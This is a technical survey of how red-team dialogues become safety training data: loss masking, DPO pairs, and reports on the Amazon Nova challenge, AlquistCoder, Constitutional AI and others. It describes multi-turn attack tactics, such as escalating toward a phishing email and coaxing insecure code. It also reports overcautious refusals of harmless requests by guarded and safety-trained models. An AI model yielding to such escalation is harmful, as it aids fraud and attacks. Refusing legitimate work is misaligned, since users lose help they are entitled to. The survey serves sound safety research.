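# Turning red-team dialogues into safety training data: supervised examples and DPO preference pairs from failed and corrected responses

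## What a red-team dialogue contains and how it becomes training data

Red teaming a language model means attacking it on purpose to find out where it produces harmful text. The attacker may be a person or a program, and the attack is often a conversation. A red-team dialogue is the record of such a conversation. Developers use these records to measure how safe a model is and as training data. They can use a good answer to an attack as an example to imitate, or pair a bad answer with a better one.

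The idea predates current chatbots. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe. They retrained the classifier on those messages and had the workers attack the new version. After three rounds of 1,000 messages each, the classifier had an F1 score of 67.6 out of 100 on the workers' attacks (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms). A classifier trained on the same number of offensive messages, written without trying to fool a model, scored 41.8. On ordinary offensive messages, the attack-trained classifier scored lower than the other one, 83.7 against 88.0, so training on attacks mostly improved the detection of attacks.

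In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had 324 US crowdworkers attack text-writing assistants in 38,961 conversations, most of them one to four turns long. At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible responses, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each record therefore held the messages, a comparison for each turn and a score for the whole conversation. The researchers let the workers decide what "harmful" meant, and about 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the labels depend heavily on the judgement of a few people.

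### A dialogue in four turns

Suppose a user wants a phishing email, a message that imitates a trusted sender to get the reader's password. The user first asks why people fall for such emails, and the model gives a general answer. In the second turn, the user asks for an email that appears to come from a bank, and the model refuses. In the third, the user says the email is for a staff training course and asks for only the opening paragraph, which the model writes. In the fourth, the user types "Good, now finish it", and the model writes the rest.

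Let $u_1$ to $u_4$ be the user's messages and $a_1$ to $a_4$ the model's responses. $a_2$ is a refusal, and $a_3$ and $a_4$ are failed responses, meaning responses that a judge labelled harmful. If the user had given up after the second turn, the dialogue would count as a successful defence, which is a red-team dialogue with no harmful response.

With tens of thousands of dialogues, an automatic judge, which is a model or classifier, often labels responses as safe or harmful in place of a person. Ganguli and colleagues built an early one by training a model on the workers' comparisons to give more harmful responses a lower score. Automatic judges also make mistakes. *ACEA* (2026), which describes a platform for matching attack programs against defences, lists among the field's problems that a language model acting as judge cannot distinguish a real leak of confidential data from a plausible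 invention. In the phishing dialogue, $a_3$ is the difficult response to judge, because an opening paragraph in a bank's voice could pass for course material. If the judge labels it safe, $a_3$ goes into the data as a good response.

### Context and response

A training script needs a boundary between input and output, usually placed just before one of the model's responses. Everything before that response is the context, $x$, and the response itself is $y$. For the last failure, $x$ runs from $u_1$ through $u_4$, including the model's first three responses, and $y$ is $a_4$.

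A training record should include the conversation that led to the failure as well as the message that drew it. Here that message is "Good, now finish it", which is harmless by itself. A model that learned to refuse it would turn away people who want help with a cover letter. Dinan and colleagues found that whether a message is offensive depends critically on the conversation around it. *MUSE* (2025), a method for generating multi-turn attacks and training against them, stores each successful attack with the complete dialogue history up to that turn, the unsafe response, and a safer version that a model produces by reflecting on the unsafe one. It also stores intermediate turns that its search through possible attacks scored as risky. Under this scheme, $a_3$ could get its own record even though the attack was not yet complete.

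Some researchers leave the conversation history out of the training data. *TRACE* (2026) trains on pairs built from single requests and tests on multi-turn attacks, so it relies on protection learned from the former carrying over to the latter. However, it also modifies the training objective, and it cites two benchmarks on which safety at each turn did not ensure safety over a whole conversation.

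A corrected response is a safe replacement for a failed one, written by a person, another model or the same model. The team has to choose which response to replace. If it replaces $a_3$ with a refusal, the record has to end there, because the user's next message is a request to finish a paragraph that no longer exists. If it replaces $a_4$, the bad paragraph stays in the context, and the model learns from the correction how to stop partway through a task it has already begun. A deployed model may need to know both how to refuse at the outset and how to stop partway.

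### Four records from one conversation

Hugging Face, the company that maintains the open-source training library TRL, sets out the standard record types in Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*. Applied to the phishing dialogue, with $c_4$ for the corrected version of $a_4$, they look like this:

| Record | Context | Response | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal as example | $u_1, a_1, u_2$ | $a_2$ | Supervised fine-tuning |
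| Correction as example | $u_1$ to $u_4$, with $a_1$ to $a_3$ | $c_4$ | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Preference pair | $u_1$ to $u_4$, with $a_1$ to $a_3$ | $c_4$ chosen, $a_4$ rejected | Direct Preference Optimization |
| Prompt alone | $u_1$ to $u_4$, with $a_1$ to $a_3$ | none | Reinforcement learning |

The preference pair holds the most information. Deleting the rejected response leaves a supervised example, and deleting both responses leaves a prompt, but the responses can't be recovered from the prompt alone. A failed response with no written correction can still be used in TRL's format for single responses labeled good or bad. Some methods related to DPO accept this format, but DPO itself does not.

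A correctly formatted pair can still teach a model to give harmful responses. When a worker picks the more harmful of two responses, the other may be harmful too, but a script that marks it as chosen will train the model to prefer it. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) describes SafeDPO, a DPO variant that addresses this by adding a safety label to each response, and so depends on those labels being accurate. It discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe and swaps the order when only the chosen response is unsafe.

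In the prompt-only case, the model writes new responses during training, and a scoring rule or another model rewards the better ones. Developers can combine this with supervised examples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes including a small amount of supervised data for each principle to seed the behaviour before reinforcement learning on that principle. Safety examples made up less than 2% of the supervised mixture.

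### The supervised loss, and which turns it covers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the probability of a given target response. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write the whole record as a sequence of tokens $s$. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

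$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in M} \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $s_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to that token at that point. $M$ is the set of positions that count. A token that the model already considers certain adds nothing to the loss, and an improbable one adds a lot. If $M$ covers exactly one response $y$, the sum comes to $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the negative log probability of the whole response given its context.

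$M$ matters a good deal for red-team data. If the refusal $c_4$ replaces $a_4$ in the complete phishing dialogue, a script that computes the loss on all of the model's turns will raise the probability of $c_4$, but also that of $a_3$, the bank paragraph. The record meant to correct the last turn then also trains the model to repeat the earlier failure. A script that computes the loss only on the last turn avoids this, because $a_3$ stays in the context but is not a training target. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between invented personas, gives this final-turn loss in the same form, with the history used only as context.

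Both choices are in common use, and the default depends on the tool:

- In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a record split into prompt and completion counts only the completion by default. For a whole conversation, a separate setting restricts the loss to the assistant's messages, and that means all of them.
- OpenAI's hosted service, which the company is winding down, trains on every assistant message unless told otherwise, according to documentation that a developer quoted in the forum post *How to assign weights during chat based fine tuning?*. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* gives the remedy: a weight of 0 on any message that the model should not learn.
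- The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both in one model family. The variant that answers directly learned from every assistant turn. The variant that reasons before answering learned only from the last.

Scoring only the last turn wastes the good turns before it. For the reasoning variant, the Mellum 2 team used those turns by making a different assistant turn the target in each sample, so one dialogue produced up to five training samples. The phishing dialogue would produce four, and a careful team would drop the samples that end in $a_3$ and $a_4$ or replace those responses with corrections.

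*One-Pass to Reason* (2025) explains that an ordinary dialogue can go through the model once in training, with the loss computed on all assistant turns together. This is harder with reasoning models, which discard their reasoning from earlier turns before processing the next message. In a single pass over the full text, the context for later turns would include earlier reasoning that is absent when the model is in use.

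### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs. Let $y^+$ be the chosen response (here $c_4$) and $y^-$ the rejected one ($a_4$), both following the same context $x$. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The new symbols are these:

- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy against which DPO measures change. In Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* it is by default the model as it stood before DPO began.
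- $r(y)$ is $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the change in the log probability of response $y$ since the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number, set by the developer, that scales the bracket.

Each $r$ compares the trained model with the reference model on one response. At the start the two models are identical, so both values of $r$ are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the correction has become twice as probable as it was and the phishing email a quarter as probable. The bracket is then $\log 2 + \log 4$, about 2.08. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen only to 0.59, so further training can still reduce it substantially. With $\beta = 1$ the same shift lowers the loss to 0.12, leaving little to gain from further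 change. In this sense, a high $\beta$ keeps the model close to its old behaviour, which is how OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* explains the setting to customers. However, Cherednichenko and Klypa tried a range of values on a Llama 3.1 model and found that $\beta$ did not predictably limit how far DPO moved it from the reference model. At 0.01 the quality of the responses collapsed.

The bracket would also equal 2.08 if the correction had become half as probable and the phishing email one-sixteenth as probable. The loss depends only on the gap between these two changes, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

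Developers often run the two methods in sequence. OpenAI recommends first running SFT on some of the preferred responses, then running DPO on the resulting model. The phishing correction could then be used twice, first as a target to imitate and later as the preferred response in a pair.

### Who wrote the responses, and how to score the result

The model wrote $a_4$ in the phishing dialogue, so $a_4$ is an on-policy response if that same model is now in training. A correction from a person or another model is off-policy. Razin and colleagues apply the distinction to whole pairs. A pair is on-policy if the model generates both candidates and a rater labels them, and off-policy if both come from a fixed dataset. Red-team pairs often fit neither category because they combine the model's own failure with someone else's correction. An email that last year's model wrote is also off-policy for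 this year's model, which might never have written it.

Researchers often test such training with two measures, attack success rate and over-refusal. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that draw a response judged harmful. It depends on whether researchers count dialogues or responses, since the phishing dialogue is either one successful attack or four responses, two of which failed. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and researchers usually report it as the share refused from a set of harmless test prompts, many of them worded to look suspicious. Refusing the user's first question, about why people fall for phishing, would be over-refusal.

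Neither number is enough alone, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Ganguli and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their hardest model to attack, which drew sixteen responses and kept the least harmful. It tended to stay harmless by being evasive. Training data with too many refusals can have a similar effect. OpenAI warns that if 60% of the responses in a dataset decline to answer, when only 5% should do so in use, the model will probably refuse far too often. A dataset built only from red-team dialogues carries this risk because refusal is the right answer to so many of the prompts.

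### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether all this makes a model safer. Dataset reports describe the training data and how a model behaved after training on them. They can establish that a method worked at least once, but seldom which part of it was responsible. Theoretical analyses derive how the losses above change the probabilities of particular responses. They can show that a given failure is possible, and why, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens in a large model. Controlled experiments keep the prompts and the starting model fixed and change one thing, such as the loss, the author of the safe response or the share of refusals. They are the best guide to cause and effect for the models and attacks that the researchers tried. Label audits measure how often the judge was wrong, or how often people disagree about what is harmful, and their results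 affect how to interpret every attack success rate in the other studies. Developers' reports on released models show what companies do at full scale, where the red-team data are one of many changes in the same training run.

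## Dataset reports: successful defences and corrections as supervised examples

The simplest way to train on red-team dialogues is to keep the ones in which a model resisted the attack and have another model imitate them. In *Adversarial Arena* (2026), Goyal, Sahai and colleagues describe how Amazon did this, collecting dialogues from a competition between universities, filtering them and training a model on the result. The dialogues were about AI help with programming, where a response can do harm by giving the user code with a security hole they never asked for or by helping a user who wants to attack someone else's computer.

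### The competition

Five university teams built attackers, which are programs that talk to a coding assistant and try to make it fail. Five other teams built defenders, the assistants themselves. In each of four tournaments, every attacker met every defender, and each of the 25 pairs had 200 conversations of at most five prompts and five responses. This gave 20,000 conversations, of which 19,683 remained after Amazon discarded those cut short by technical errors. The programs produced more than 96,000 conversations in all, but most came from practice runs, which Amazon did not label.

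Every defending team started from the same 8-billion-parameter coding model, which Amazon had built for the challenge. The rules, described in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), allowed teams to retrain the model, change its system prompt (the instructions that precede the conversation), screen requests with classifiers, and screen or repair answers. Each defender was therefore a system of several parts, and the dataset contains that system's final responses.

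To stop defenders from winning by refusing everything, Amazon also tested them on harmless tasks and multiplied each defender's defence success rate by $(U/100)^4$, where $U$ is its performance on those tasks as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100. In the first tournament, one defender held off 87.1% of attacks but kept only 74.66% of the original model's usefulness, which reduced its score to 27.06. It finished below a defender that held off 50.3% of attacks with no loss of usefulness. Attackers lost points for repetition, measured by word overlap between their successful attacks.

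Over the first three tournaments, the share of conversations in which a defender helped with a cyberattack fell from 12% to 5% and then 4%. The share with vulnerable code rose from 19% to 28%, then fell to 21%. Most attackers found vulnerable code easier to get, and later in the competition they concentrated on it to score points. As a result, the dataset has many more examples of vulnerable code than a designer might have chosen.

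### How Amazon labelled the conversations

To label each conversation, Amazon first ran all the Python code in the defender's responses through CodeGuru, a program that looks for security faults in code without running it. Amazon counted the whole conversation as a successful attack if the code had even one fault of medium severity or worse. If CodeGuru found nothing, three annotators with cybersecurity experience read the conversation and voted on whether the defender had helped with a malicious request. When they disagreed, the majority decided.

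CodeGuru sometimes flags safe code. Goyal and colleagues accepted this because they had no practical way to check every finding by hand or to run the code. A false alarm does less harm to a training set than a missed fault, because it only removes a good conversation, while a missed fault puts vulnerable code among the responses to imitate. The faults also vary widely in seriousness. The most frequent finding in the third tournament, with 1,221 occurrences, was a resource leak, where a program fails to release something it has opened, such as a file. The second most frequent, with 1,180, was command injection, which can let an outsider run commands on the machine.

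The human annotators judged the attacker's request rather than the defender's code, because deciding whether each snippet was malicious would have been slow and error-prone. As Sahai and colleagues explain, if the request was malicious and the defender replied with any code, the defender lost, even if the code was harmless. For example, if an attacker asks for a program that secretly records keystrokes and the defender offers one that detects such recorders, the defender loses, though many people would call that a good answer. A training set filtered on these labels will therefore contain few answers of this kind and many plain refusals.

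### Which conversations became training data

Goyal and colleagues made two training sets, one for each kind of harm. For secure code, they kept the 9,942 conversations in which CodeGuru found no vulnerable code in any of the defender's responses. For malicious requests, they kept the 13,336 conversations in which annotators found neither code nor detailed explanations that would assist an attack. They filtered each set for only one kind of failure, so a conversation in the secure-code set could include help with a cyberattack and therefore not be a fully successful defence.

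The sizes of the two sets are hard to reconcile. According to the labelling procedure, the annotators saw only conversations that CodeGuru had passed, so all 13,336 conversations in the second set should also have qualified for the first. Yet the first set is smaller, and Goyal and colleagues do not explain why. They may have dropped conversations that contained no code, or counted minor faults that the tournament scoring ignored. If they dropped conversations without code, they would have removed most of the refusals from the secure-code set.

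Both filters kept or discarded whole conversations. If a defender gave four good responses and failed on the fifth, they discarded all five. In the phishing dialogue, this rule would discard the refusal in the second turn along with the two failed responses after it. Amazon could have cut each conversation just before its first failure, or written a correction for the failed response, but it did neither.

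A successful defence in this dataset can be a secure program as well as a refusal. One defender, AlquistCoder from the Czech Technical University, used an input classifier. Kobza, Černý and colleagues report in *AlquistCoder* that it blocked 14.5% of real tournament prompts, marked another 4.5% as sensitive and let 81% through. They consider this largely correct, because many prompts asked for ordinary programs that are easy to write insecurely, and the right response to those is a secure program. Even so, Goyal and colleagues note that a large portion of the defenders' responses were refusals, many with similar wording.

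### What happened to Mistral-7B

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, separately on each set. They tested the resulting models on two parts of Meta's CyberSecEval benchmarks: Instruct, which contains programming requests likely to lead to vulnerable code, and MITRE, which contains requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Training set | Conversations | Measure | Before | After |
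|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vulnerable code | 9,942 | Secure code (Instruct) | 72.60% | 86.01% |
| No help with attacks | 13,336 | Refusals (MITRE) | 57.10% | 73.90% |

The headline improvements, 18.47% for secure code and 29.42% for refusals, are relative to the starting scores. Secure code rose by 13.41 percentage points from 72.60%, which cut the share of insecure answers by about half, from 27.40% to 13.99%. The other fine-tuned model's refusal rate rose by 16.80 points, but it still failed to refuse about a quarter of the malicious requests.

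Goyal and colleagues report no test of either fine-tuned model on harmless requests, so their results don't measure over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the MITRE part. More refusals could also raise the secure-code score, since a response without code contains no vulnerable code. Amazon already had suitable tests. It had written harmless programming problems for the defenders, disguised with the attackers' tricks, and conversations that opened with malicious requests and ended with a harmless one. Without results from similar tests on Mistral-7B, the reported scores don't show how much of the gain came from distinguishing malicious requests from harmless ones and how much came from refusing more requests of every kind.

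There is a particular reason to worry about this here. The target responses came from guarded systems, and guards can be overcautious. Kobza and colleagues tested their final system with and without its guards on CyberSecEval 2, a later version of the benchmark. With the guards it refused 12.0% of legitimate requests for help with cybersecurity, and without them 3.87%. In return, the share of secure answers to programming instructions rose only from 92.59% to 94.01%. Mistral-7B was trained to reproduce in one step what such systems had produced in several, and this would include any unnecessary refusals that the guards had caused. (The targets are also off-policy, and whether that helps or hurts is a separate question, which needs its own experiments.)

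The MITRE test was also not fully independent of the training data. Kobza and colleagues had trained AlquistCoder on malicious questions from the MITRE part of CyberSecEval, paired with refusals, and some of Mistral-7B's training targets were AlquistCoder's responses. This indirect exposure is much weaker than training on the test questions, since the tournament prompts came from the attackers, but it may have made this benchmark a little easier than an unrelated one.

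With those reservations, the experiment shows that training on the data was better than not training on it, for this model and these two measures. Goyal and colleagues made no other comparison. They did not train another copy of Mistral-7B on an equal number of safe responses from a different source, such as one strong model answering the same prompts, and they did not try DPO with the failed conversations. We therefore don't know whether either alternative would have worked better.

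Goyal and colleagues justify holding a competition by arguing that independent teams produce more varied data than any one team would. They measured the distance between conversations using Mistral-7B's internal activations, and found a small difference: an average of 0.290 between conversations from the same attacker and 0.321 between those from different attackers. They also report no run comparing training on one team's conversations with training on an equally large mixture, which would be needed to show whether the variety improves training. They conclude that the data became more effective from one tournament to the next, but give no fine-tuning results for separate tournaments.

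### Training on the reply after a failure

Amazon's fine-tuning left the failures out, but some competitors used them. According to Sahai and colleagues, the Virginia Tech team took tournament cases in which its model had failed and generated similar ones as training data. By then, researchers had been looking for ways to use failures in supervised training for several years. Three early attempts are worth knowing for their methods, although their models were much weaker than current ones and the numbers are mostly of historical interest.

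*SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) keeps the failure in the conversation and trains the model to respond when someone objects to it. The dataset starts from 7,049 four-message excerpts from an earlier collection of attacks on chatbots, each ending in an unsafe message. Crowdworkers wrote objections to the unsafe messages. Other crowdworkers then replied to the objections, with instructions to be polite, accept the criticism and steer the conversation in a friendlier direction. Of 11,246 replies, 7,881 passed a round of checks. The context $x$ is the excerpt plus the objection, and the target $y$ is the reply.

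They fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot on these dialogues, mixed in equal weight with ordinary conversation. The original chatbot apologised in 19.2% of its replies to objections, and often defended what it had said or ignored the complaint. After training, it apologised in about 90%. Raters comparing the two models' replies picked the fine-tuned model's as more likely to lead to a civil conversation 83% of the time.

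Ung and colleagues warn that training on the recovery dialogues alone would produce a model that apologises constantly. One of their variants had this problem even with ordinary conversation mixed in. The ordinary conversations came with short descriptions of the speakers and the recovery dialogues did not, so a missing description could serve as a cue for an apology. The word "sorry" appeared in 25% of the variant's replies in ordinary conversation, and only 40% of those replies suited the context. When the researchers removed the descriptions from all the data, "sorry" appeared in 6.09% of replies, close to the original chatbot's 4.70%.

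The lesson applies to refusals as much as to apologies. If the safety examples in a training mixture differ superficially from the ordinary ones, such as in length or layout, a model can learn to respond to that difference. Removing the descriptions did not solve every problem, though. In one test conversation about the history of voting, the user reacted to the fact that women once could not vote with "Oh that's so sexist!", and the final model apologised as if it had been accused. Five stock apologies also made up 85% of its replies to objections.

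A more basic limitation is that training does not make the original unsafe message any less likely, because the target comes after it. Ung and colleagues state that their model would promise to reflect on what it had said and could then say it again. The method also works only if the user objects. In the phishing dialogue, the user wants the email and would have no reason to complain.

### Rewriting the failed response

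Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the failed response itself. Their method at Anthropic had a supervised stage followed by a reinforcement learning stage, in which a model's preference labels for harmlessness took the place of human ones. In the supervised stage, a model wrote corrections of its own failures. The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, which complied with harmful requests fairly readily, and went through these steps:

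1. They gave the model a red-team prompt and sampled a response.
2. They asked the model to point out what was harmful in that response.
3. They asked it to rewrite the response without the harmful content.
4. They put the rewritten response after the original prompt, leaving out the first response and the critique.

In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an invented app. The critique calls this an invasion of privacy, and the rewritten response advises against it. The training record holds only the user's question and the rewritten response. Because this record has the same form as the original exchange, the critique and rewriting can be repeated. They did this four times for each prompt, each time randomly drawing one of 16 pairs of critique and rewriting instructions, which are the principles of the "constitution".

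The dataset used 42,496 prompts written by people, from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming work, and 140,335 generated by a model. With four revisions per prompt, that makes about 731,000 safe responses. To keep the model useful, the researchers added two ordinary responses to each of 135,296 harmless prompts, or about 271,000 responses. They used this mixture to fine-tune a pretrained model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

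The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. Asking for a rewrite without a critique worked about as well for large models but worse for small ones. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions continued to raise the harmlessness score but lowered the helpfulness score. Both scores came from models trained on human judgements, and the harmlessness score is less reliable at the high end. The revisions need checking more than the critiques do, because the critiques are not included in the training data.

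Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only model that had written its training data, but more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also found it less helpful than either. The comparison with the reinforcement-learning model is weak evidence about the quality of the corrections, because the two models differed in training method as well as data source. Bai and colleagues included the supervised stage mainly so that reinforcement learning would start from a model that already gave roughly the right kind of response.

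### Penalising the failed response

A correction raises the probability of a good response and leaves the bad one to look after itself. Bhardwaj and Poria (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, tried to push the bad response down as well. They used ChatGPT to generate 9,536 conversations in which an assistant responded safely to someone pursuing a harmful question, and 7,356 counterparts in which the assistant's responses were harmful. They then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, in two ways. The safe-only model learned from the safe conversations, together with general chat and ordinary questions and answers. For the penalised model, they put 200 training steps before this, with the loss

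$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{safe}} \ell \;-\; 0.1\sum_{\substack{\text{harmful}\\ \ell \le 1}} \ell \;+\; \sum_{\substack{\text{harmful}\\ \ell > 1}} \ell\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary supervised loss on one conversation, and $N$ is the number of conversations in the batch. Because of the minus sign on the middle term, reducing $\mathcal{L}$ makes the harmful responses less probable. Nothing in that term limits how improbable they can become, and Bhardwaj and Poria found that the model eventually stopped generating text. They therefore added the last term. Once a harmful response is improbable enough for its loss to exceed 1, the sign changes and training makes the response more probable again.

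They asked the models 200 harmful questions in three ways, ranging from a direct question to an elaborate attack, and averaged the attack success rates. They also tested whether the models gave a higher probability to the more helpful, honest or harmless answer in each of about 200 pairs.

| Model | Attack success rate | Better answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 47.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained further on general chat | 47.3% | 64.8% |
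| Safe-only | 42.1% | 67.1% |
| Penalised | 49.2% | 70.1% |

Training on the safe conversations helped somewhat, but the most elaborate attack still succeeded against the safe-only model 76.5% of the time. Further training on general chat did almost nothing to reduce attack success (second row), so the improvement must have come from the safe conversations or from the ordinary questions and answers added alongside them. The Mistral-7B experiment lacks this check.

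The penalty cancelled this improvement and left the model slightly easier to attack than the original, even though its score on the comparisons was the best of the four. Recognising the better of two finished answers is evidently a different skill from producing a safe one under attack. The set of comparisons is also small. In the harmless category, which has about 50 questions, the penalised model scored 81.0% against the original's 68.9%, a difference of roughly six answers.

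Bhardwaj and Poria attribute the poor result to unstable training. They had to stop the penalty after 200 steps because longer runs damaged the model's general abilities. The last term of the loss may also have contributed, because it trains the model to produce harmful responses that it was already unlikely to give, with ten times the weight of the penalty. No run tests these explanations separately, so the result is stronger evidence against this particular way of penalising failures than against the general idea.

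### Separate data for SFT and DPO in AlquistCoder

Kobza and colleagues used SFT to teach AlquistCoder what to do, and reserved most of its mistakes for DPO.

The SFT data contained about 700,000 examples, about 500,000 of them synthetic and the rest from public datasets. Much of it was ordinary programming and conversation. For malicious requests, Mistral Large 2 wrote the requests and Claude 3.5 wrote the refusals. For insecure code, Mistral Large 2 wrote a program with a known type of fault. Claude 3.5 then wrote a question that would call for such a program and answered it with a repaired version, which the team checked with CodeGuru. The team also included conversations that mixed harmless and harmful requests, so that the trained model would keep helping with harmless requests after a refusal.

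None of this depended on how AlquistCoder behaved. After SFT, the team found from its tournament and practice results that it still wrote a lot of vulnerable code and went along with many malicious requests. They then built about 22,000 preference pairs around these weaknesses. For failures from the competition, the rejected response was the one AlquistCoder had written, and the chosen response was a correction by Claude, refined using CodeGuru. In other pairs, both responses came from outside models. Some pairs dealt with faults unrelated to security, such as AlquistCoder answering as if it were the user, or with refusals of harmless questions that followed a malicious one.

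The team gives two reasons for adding DPO. First, SFT only shows a model good behaviour, whereas DPO also shows it what to avoid. Second, SFT computes its loss token by token, while DPO uses the complete response, which should suit a property like code security. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because both losses depend on the log probability of the complete response.

The team tested the system after each stage. The harmless requests in the last column came at the end of conversations in which most earlier requests were malicious.

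| Stage | Secure code | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's original model | 42.8% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| After SFT | 73.6% | 17% | 26.0% |
| After DPO, first version | 90.0% | 10% | 36.5% |
| After DPO, second version | 91.2% | 9.2% | 1.7% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of either method. The three AlquistCoder rows are for the whole system, including its guards, while the first row is for a model alone. The team also didn't test the 22,000 corrections as extra SFT examples, so some of the improvement credited to DPO may have come from having more data aimed at known weaknesses.

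The last column shows that after SFT the system refused about a quarter of the harmless requests, although it looked much safer on both security measures. The first version of DPO made these refusals more frequent. The second version cut them to 1.7% with no loss of security, so that level of security did not require so many refusals. If Kobza and colleagues had measured only security, as Goyal and colleagues did with Mistral-7B, the first DPO version would have seemed nearly ready to use.

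## Dataset reports: failed and corrected responses as preference pairs

Researchers who build preference pairs from conversations, such as Kobza and colleagues, mostly follow the same steps. They find the failed response, keep the conversation before it, obtain a safe replacement, and check both responses.

### From a failed dialogue to a pair

The unsafe response in a failed dialogue can be hard to find because people often label whole dialogues. In *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), 48 master's students in Rome attacked a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly in Italian. The organisers recorded whether each attack succeeded, but not which response was unsafe. The researchers then ran two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on every turn of 597 dialogues. The smaller version flagged at least one response in 202 dialogues, and in 87 of these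 the model gave a safe response after an unsafe one. A script that always takes the last response of a failed dialogue as the rejected one would therefore sometimes pick a safe response.

Labelling every turn with a classifier introduces errors. The smaller version agreed with the organisers on 77% of the dialogues and the larger on 70%. The published percentages imply that the organisers judged the attack successful in only about 74 of the 202 dialogues that the smaller version flagged. Some of the others may contain a harmful response that fell short of the attacker's goal, but some are probably false alarms. If a false alarm goes into a preference pair, DPO trains the model away from a harmless response.

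Other researchers produce failures on purpose. *QA-LIGN* (2025) built a DPO baseline with chosen responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rejected responses from an uncensored variant of the same model. *X-Boundary* (2025) sent multi-turn attacks to a DeepSeek model and kept the responses that a classifier labelled harmful. Both methods supply plenty of harmful text, but the responses are off-policy, so making them less probable may do little to correct the trained model's own mistakes.

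The correction can come from a larger model. Llama-3.1-405B wrote the safe responses in the 11,200 multi-turn pairs released with the Red Queen attack, according to *TRACE* (a different paper from the one of that name mentioned earlier). The correction can also come from the model that failed. In either case, the builder has to keep the failed response to form a preference pair. *X-Teaming* (2025) replaced the harmful responses in successful attacks with refusals written to be helpful, so its 30,695 conversations are supervised examples rather than preference pairs.

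The last step is to check that the chosen response is safe and the rejected one harmful. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model, which gives each response a safety score, using pairs from a public dataset of more than 300,000. Including pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses made the model worse on their own test set, and when they read such pairs they found little difference in safety between the responses. They kept only the 51,166 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. A chatbot trained with DPO learns from the same kind of comparison, so the excluded pairs would probably harm it too.

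SafeDPO builds a similar filter into the training method. Another option is to require a minimum difference in score between the two responses. For some of their reward model's data, Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least three points on a five-point scale. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar rule using automatic scores for helpfulness and safety.

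### Adding single-turn failures to general preference data

Zhang and colleagues also used DPO to make a chatbot safer. Their chatbot was Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model that had already gone through SFT and then DPO on general preference pairs. To find its weaknesses, they had GPT-3.5 write about 128,000 test questions from a list of 2,255 specific risks, in styles that ranged from direct questions to role play. Zephyr answered 24,250 of them, and GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The 3,808 answers that scored below 3, about 16%, became the rejected responses. They then told GPT-3.5 to write safe and helpful answers, which became the chosen responses.

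The researchers added these pairs to the roughly 62,000 in Zephyr's original DPO data, an increase of about 6%. They then reran DPO from the SFT model instead of continuing from the finished chatbot. The new model therefore differs from the old one mainly in the added pairs, which makes this before-and-after comparison more informative than most. Another team had trained the original model, so a rerun of its recipe without the added pairs would have been a better baseline.

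| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score on AdvBench | −3.43 | 11.15 |
| Safety score on BeaverTails | 3.04 | 9.20 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 2.8% | 16.0% |

AdvBench and BeaverTails are public datasets that other researchers built for testing and training safety. The reward model's safety scores have no fixed scale, but higher is safer. The new model's response scored higher than the old model's on about 90% of AdvBench requests and 80.5% of BeaverTails requests. The new model's scores also varied much less, so it was more consistent as well as safer on average.

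XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Zephyr refused 7 of them (2.8%) before the training and 40 (16%) after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method does not cause exaggerated caution, partly because GPT-4 refused 13.2% on the same test. That conclusion is generous, since refusals rose nearly sixfold after such a small addition to the data.

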